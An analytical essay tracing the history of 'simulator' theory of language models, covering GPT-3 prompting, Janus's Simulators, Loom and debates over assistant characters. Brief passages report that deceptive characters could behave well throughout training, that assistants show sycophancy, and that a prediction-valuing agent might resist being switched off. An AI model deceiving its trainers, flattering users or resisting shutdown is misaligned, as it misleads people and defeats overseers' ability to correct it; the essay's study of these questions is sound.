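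Neural networks didn't need an assistant prompt to chat. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, both from 2020, could hold open-ended conversations because their developers had trained them on dialogue. OpenAI's chat preset included a helpful AI assistant about a year and a half before Anthropic published its prompt in a 2021 paper. The preset described the character in less detail, with a few adjectives where Anthropic wrote 14 conversations. By late 2021 the web also held plenty of GPT-3 transcripts in the preset's format, as well as decades of stories about fictional computers, so the claim that models had nothing to go on is too strong.

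### How much later training fills in

The assistants people use in 2026 have had far more training than a prompt can supply. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes how developers train a base model, prompt it to play a chatbot, and then use rewards and punishments until that character becomes the default. On this account, the prompt matters because reward training needs some behaviour to start from, though developers can also provide that starting behaviour through written demonstrations.

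In a reply to nostalgebraist, evhub accepted most of the essay but argued that later training outweighs what a model has learned from stories about AI. In his example, writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds between a good character and a bad one by a couple of bits, while later training applies vastly more pressure. If the odds start even, two bits make the bad character four times as likely as the good one. If later training then provides 20 bits of evidence for the good character, it becomes about 262,000 times as likely as the bad one.

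A commenter on *the void* pointed out the gap in this argument, which is that many different characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout training. If two characters act identically, training gives no evidence for one over the other, so the odds in the example would stay at four to one for the bad character. The disagreement is then about how many situations training covers, which neither side measured. Vivek Hebbar also doubted that training resembles Bayesian inference closely enough for this kind of calculation, and thought evhub's point reduced the worry by half at best.

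Commenters used sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a test case. One blamed it on reinforcement learning from human ratings rather than on anything in the original character. A reply cited studies that found sycophancy was present before that training and grew little during it. Someone else accepted those studies but thought that reinforcement learning had caused a well-known episode of sycophancy at OpenAI, and that companies had begun training harder for user approval in 2024. The first commenter came to think that most base models are already sycophantic and that later training makes some kinds of sycophancy worse in some models.

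Chris Leong replied that the void is smaller than it used to be, because companies now write detailed specifications. According to Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models is over 35,000 tokens long, roughly six times the length of the 2021 prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used an earlier version in training. Length alone doesn't determine whether a model takes on the character described. nostalgebraist favours detailed specifications and would drop the separate training for helpfulness and harmlessness, arguing that a well-written character would have those traits anyway.

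Richard Ngo questioned whether underspecified characters are peculiar to AI, since a child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves and work out the details later. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) makes a similar case from improvised acting and from how people change their speech in different company. These replies weaken the idea that an underspecified character is strange, but not the practical worry about what fills in the missing details. Another commenter answered that people have needs that limit which characters they will adopt, whereas a language model has only the text.

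One reader proposed training a base model to imitate a real, well-documented person, then testing whether it behaves more consistently than an assistant does. The blogger nostalgebraist had already built a similar bot, fine-tuned on nostalgebraist's own posts, but its early versions ran on GPT-2, which was too weak for a meaningful comparison.

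## Which simulator ideas were present by the end of 2021

Early assistant prompts worked because a base model can write a character's lines without being that character. In September 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus that made this distinction the basis of a general theory of base models. Janus called the model a simulator and used "simulacrum" for anything that appears in its text, whether a person, a conversation or a storm.

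Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and simulacra to the things those laws govern. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so the failure is attributed to the student rather than to physics. Likewise, a wrong answer in GPT-3's text belongs to one simulacrum, and another prompt may produce a simulacrum that gets it right.

The theory rests on four claims:

- The model is distinct from the characters it generates.
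- It can generate agents, meaning characters that pursue goals, without being an agent itself.
- Training on prediction pushes it to model the processes that produced its training text.
- The prompt sets the initial conditions, and each new token moves the simulation forward one step.

People had published a recognisable version of all four by February 2021. The arguments about a predictor's goals and incentives mostly came later.

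### The chameleon and the role-player

In July 2020 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that takes the shape of many agents, or an engine that drives them, and suggested that people should perhaps ask whether those agents are conscious. His description distinguishes the model from the characters it produces, which can have goals even if the model has none. Janus quoted the passage two years later.

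Part of the idea is older than GPT-3. Janus also credited a short 2019 forum post discussing GPT-2, by a user called Gurkenglas. The post describes text prediction as a possible route to superintelligence that doesn't automatically lead to a utility maximiser, an agent that always acts to get as much as possible of whatever it values.

Branwen thought of GPT-3 as an actor. He wrote that it cares deeply about role-playing as accurately as possible, and that "there is nothing under the mask beyond raw intelligence". The expanded online version of Reynolds and McDonell's prompt-programming argument quotes this passage and lists its last correction in November 2021, so Branwen had probably written it by then.

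Janus objected to the idea that GPT-3 cares about its roles. An agent that valued accurate prediction might try to make text more predictable, improve its own abilities and stop people from switching it off. Janus saw no reason to expect this from GPT-3 and preferred to say that it role-plays without being a role-player. After talking to Branwen, Janus concluded that Branwen's view was closer to treating physics as a kind of agent, so the two may have disagreed less than their wording suggests.

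### From better prediction to a world model

Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, explained why predicting text should lead a model to learn about the world. The argument starts from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. This minimum is the entropy of text:

H(X) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x)

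Here P(x) is the true probability of a text *x*. If a model gives it the probability Q(x) instead, a standard result is that

loss = H(X) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

The last term is the divergence used in context distillation. Gao's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Mistakes in grammar and spelling add a lot to the loss, so a model learns to avoid them early.
2. Once it has done so, most of the remaining improvement has to come from subtler things, such as logical consistency, how people behave and how the world works.
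3. GPT-3's results suggest that larger models will keep reducing the loss.
4. Larger models should therefore develop better models of the world.

As a rough illustration, not a measurement, Gao suggested that each stage covers half the remaining distance to human writing. Stringing plausible words together gets a model 50% of the way, grammar brings it to 75%, staying on topic to 87.5% and logical consistency to 93.75%.

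Gao thought the last step of the argument was the most likely to be wrong. Nobody knew how close the loss had to get to its minimum before a model's knowledge of the world became good enough for practical use. The argument also barely covers how a network would store or use that knowledge.

Reynolds and McDonell made a similar case in the expanded online version. A network that learns tic-tac-toe from human games doesn't need a theory of the players' minds, because a much simpler rule predicts the moves. No rule that simple predicts language, because people use it to talk about everything they can describe, including one another's thoughts. Reynolds and McDonell described the target of GPT-3's training as "the function that generated the words recorded by humans".

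Gao didn't think a world model was an agent, but proposed building an agent around one. A program would describe a situation to the language model and prompt it to list the possible actions and predict the result of each. If the goal was to own paperclips, for example, the model might predict how many the agent would have after spending $100 on the cheapest ones on eBay. A search procedure would evaluate many sequences of actions this way and choose the action with the best predicted results. The language model would then break that action into smaller tasks and turn them into code or key presses.

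Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting what would happen. Developers have since built many agents around language models, but the model usually generates the next action directly, without a search of this kind.

In this design, the agent is a program that consults the model, whereas Janus was mainly interested in agents that are characters in the text. Gao also compared a pure world model to an oracle, a hypothetical AI that only answers questions. Janus rejected that comparison because GPT-3 learned to continue text whether or not it was true. Gao's 2020 essay therefore contains one of simulator theory's main arguments but not its account of what the model is.

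### Text as a branching universe

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) described language models as "multiverse generators". If a user runs GPT-3 several times on one prompt, keeps every continuation and continues each of those, the result is a tree. Three continuations at each of six successive points give 729 endings. The tree is another way to present the formula for the probability of a text.

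They compared this tree to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In the analogy, the prompt is the present state of a universe, so it sets the initial conditions, and the model is the law that determines what can follow and how likely it is.

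Reynolds and McDonell also borrowed an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined a machine that simulates an environment and calculates how it would respond to anything a user does. A universal version could simulate every physically possible environment. They acknowledged that language models fell well short of this. The expanded online version of their paper gives a more modest example, in which GPT-3 emulates an 1823 meeting of the French Academy of Sciences attended by Pierre-Simon Laplace and Alexander von Humboldt.

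The multiverse view distinguishes uncertainty about the present from uncertainty about the future. Suppose a story begins with a stranger knocking at a farmhouse door. The stranger's identity is part of the present, even though the text hasn't revealed it, while the stranger's next action is part of the future. GPT-3 gives a single set of probabilities that combines the two. Information theory can separate them, with *S* as the present situation and *Y* as what happens next:

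H(Y | prompt) = I(Y; S | prompt) + H(Y | S, prompt)

The term on the left is the total uncertainty about what happens next. The middle term is the part that knowing the situation would remove, and the last term is the part that would remain. In an invented example, the stranger is equally likely to be a lost traveller or a thief. A traveller asks for directions 90% of the time and demands money 10% of the time, and a thief does the reverse. Overall, the two actions are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing who the stranger is would remove 0.53 bits and leave 0.47.

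A user can reduce uncertainty about the present by describing the stranger in the prompt. The rest of the uncertainty would remain even with a complete description, so the user has to generate several continuations and choose one.

The comparison with Everett is inexact in three ways. Quantum branches have amplitudes, which can cancel each other out, whereas GPT-3's probabilities never cancel. Everett's branches all exist whether or not anyone observes them, but nobody knows what a GPT-3 continuation would contain until the model generates it. A GPT-3 user can also return to an earlier point or copy a sentence from one branch to another, and nobody can do either with Everett's branches.

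Another difference is that a real stranger at the door already is or isn't a thief, whereas in a story GPT-3 is inventing, this may be undecided until a later token settles it. In *Simulators*, Janus described such simulations as "lazily rendered", meaning that the model fills in details only when the text needs them.

Deutsch's machine would also have to keep track of its environment. GPT-3 had access only to the text in its context window, so a door that a character had locked 3,000 tokens earlier might turn out to be open.

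One reader of the multiverse argument objected that a chess program could also be called a multiverse generator, since any process that chooses among scored options at each step produces a branching tree. That seems right. GPT-3's tree is more interesting because people can read its branches and care about the differences, but the branching doesn't show that the model simulates anything. The analogy is more useful for working with GPT-3 than for explaining what it is.

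### Loom and its five test users

Reynolds and McDonell built a writing tool on this idea, named Loom in the expanded online version of their paper. The user enters a prompt and chooses the number and length of continuations to generate. Loom displays them as a tree, and the user can continue any branch or return to an earlier one.

The expanded version compares several ways of writing with a model. In AI Dungeon, the player usually controls one character. With Sudowrite, a writing tool, a person writes much of the text and uses the model to explore alternatives or find phrases. Loom suits writers who want to continue several versions of a story and treat them all as genuine.

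Reynolds and McDonell thought branching at fixed intervals would work badly. After "Once upon a", for example, GPT-3 gives nearly all the probability to " time", so splitting the text there would mostly add nonsense. They proposed adaptive branching, in which the software collects different next tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, " time" is enough, so the text doesn't split. In the earlier example of the princess's home, the castle, tower and cottage together reach 90%, so the story splits three ways if the software takes the most likely tokens first. Top-p sampling would keep the same three tokens but then pick one at random instead of following them all.

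This puts branches where the next word is uncertain, which isn't always where the plot changes. The story may be the same whether the next word is "big" or "large", while a sentence that kills a character can begin with a very predictable word.

Five people tested the interface, which is enough to find out whether people can use it and to collect ideas for improving it, but not to show that branching leads to better stories. A stronger test would have more people write with Loom and with an ordinary text box, then ask readers to judge the stories without knowing which tool each writer used.

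Loom also makes it easy to underestimate the user's contribution. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reproduces a passage in which Harry Potter and Professor Quirrell discuss a page that writes itself and seem to realise that they are characters in generated text. The article calls the passage a "rigged demo" because someone had spent a long time choosing among branches.

Gao had suggested a way to measure such choices. If a user has to generate *N* samples of *L* tokens to get a good one, a model that predicts text better by about log₂(N)/L bits per token should write that well without this selection. For the best of five 100-token samples, the difference is 0.023 bits per token. By the same measure, someone who chooses among eight continuations 20 times, without typing a word of the story, supplies up to 60 bits, enough to single out one path from more than a quintillion.

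### Comparing the claims with earlier statements

The table lists the earliest clear statement found for each of Janus's four main claims, followed by two further claims from the same essay. "Present" means someone had stated the idea, even without using the words "simulator" and "simulacrum".

| Claim in *Simulators* | Earlier statement | By the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is distinct from its characters | Chalmers, July 2020: "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents" | Present |
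| It can generate agents without being one | Chalmers, July 2020: "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents" | Present |
| Prediction trains it to model the processes behind text | Gao, August 2020: "Having a model of human behavior helps you predict language better" | Present |
| A prompt sets initial conditions | Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021: "From any given present it creates a functionally infinite multitude of possible futures" | Present |
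| A predictor can simulate agents with any goal | Chalmers mentions many different agents but makes no general claim | Partial |
| Prediction training gives a model no incentive to influence its future input | None in Gao's essay or in Reynolds and McDonell's work | Absent |

Each idea in the table was in circulation by the date given. Someone may have made any of these points earlier in a chat room or on social media.

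### What needed new arguments in 2022

The largest change was from saying that GPT-3 could simulate things to saying that it was a simulator. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's expanded version listed simulations and games among the model's open-ended uses, along with fiction and lists of ideas. Janus later argued that GPT-3 does everything by simulating something, so that even when it answers a question, it is simulating a text in which somebody answers.

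Janus then argued that a predictor's goals are independent of its characters' goals, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and make them as competent as the text requires, up to the limit of its own ability. The thesis extends an older claim in AI safety, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. A better predictor doesn't have to produce more capable characters, because predicting a foolish person accurately means writing foolish things.

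During training, GPT-3's predictions don't affect the text it receives, because each next token comes from an existing document. This training therefore gives the model no incentive to influence later text to make it easier to predict. AI safety researchers already used the word "myopic" for training that rewards only immediate results, but the early writing on prompts had not applied the idea to GPT-3.

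Janus acknowledged that the conclusion holds only if the model learns what the training rewards and doesn't acquire some other goal. Janus also acknowledged that training isn't completely myopic, because it adjusts the model's computation at one token partly to help it predict later ones.

Readers still disagree about what "simulator" means. One reviewer objected that the model need not work by imitating the process that produced a text. For example, a web page might print a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the original text. The writer started with the text, but a model reading in order would have to recover it from the hash, which it could not do by repeating the writer's steps.

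Defenders of *Simulators* answered that it describes how text develops token by token and makes almost no claim about the network's internals. The reviewer replied that in this sense AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves, would be a simulator too. One defender pointed out that nobody can give AlphaZero 20 moves by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in his style. The defenders' narrower reading is easier to defend and closer to what people had observed in 2020 and 2021, when they studied GPT-3's completions but could not examine its weights.

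### A participant's account and the problem of hindsight

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* introduces a recent collection of Janus's writing. Its author lived in the same house as Janus in the summer of 2023 and wrote it partly to interest new readers, so the account is friendly. According to the preface, Janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, first in AI Dungeon and later through the API, and developed the simulator theory and the multiverse view from this experience.

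The preface places the online posts on prompt programming in the same body of work as *Simulators*, so their similarity shows one project developing over time, not two groups reaching the same conclusion. Chalmers is better evidence that the ideas were widely shared. Gao and Branwen are less independent, because the expanded prompt-programming page quotes both and Gao later commented on drafts of the 2022 essay.

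The project was also still changing. *Language Ex Machina* was written with a branching tool, and Janus reported in a note to the text that generating its branches had helped form many ideas central to the Simulators series.

According to the preface, a theory of models trained only on prediction no longer explained enough once developers rewarded models for behaving as a stable, helpful assistant, and Janus had to start again in trying to understand them. *Simulators* had listed the effects of such training as an open question, so this limits the theory's scope more than it refutes it. But the preface also says Janus's household found it hard to keep GPT-4's base model in the role of a truly helpful assistant. Evidently, a prompt couldn't reliably hold the model to the character a user wanted, even though the model could simulate many.

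Revised pages make it harder to establish who said what first. Branwen's page changed for years, and the expanded prompt-programming page may contain unlisted changes. Gao's essay has two possible dates, because its own citation gives August 17, 2020, while an early link to it contains the date August 9. The preface exists in at least two wordings. A few days make no difference to the table, but a reader could mistake a sentence added to a 2020 page in 2022 for one written in 2020.

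Hindsight biases the choice of evidence even when the dates are right. Someone who has read *Simulators* can search thousands of pages from 2020 for sentences that resemble it and ignore the rest. The same writers also described GPT-3 as a compiler, an oracle and an actor who cares about the part, and nobody at the time could know which description would last. A fairer test would be to collect everything a few of these writers published about GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, using archived copies, and ask people who had never read *Simulators* to sort the statements by what they imply about the model.
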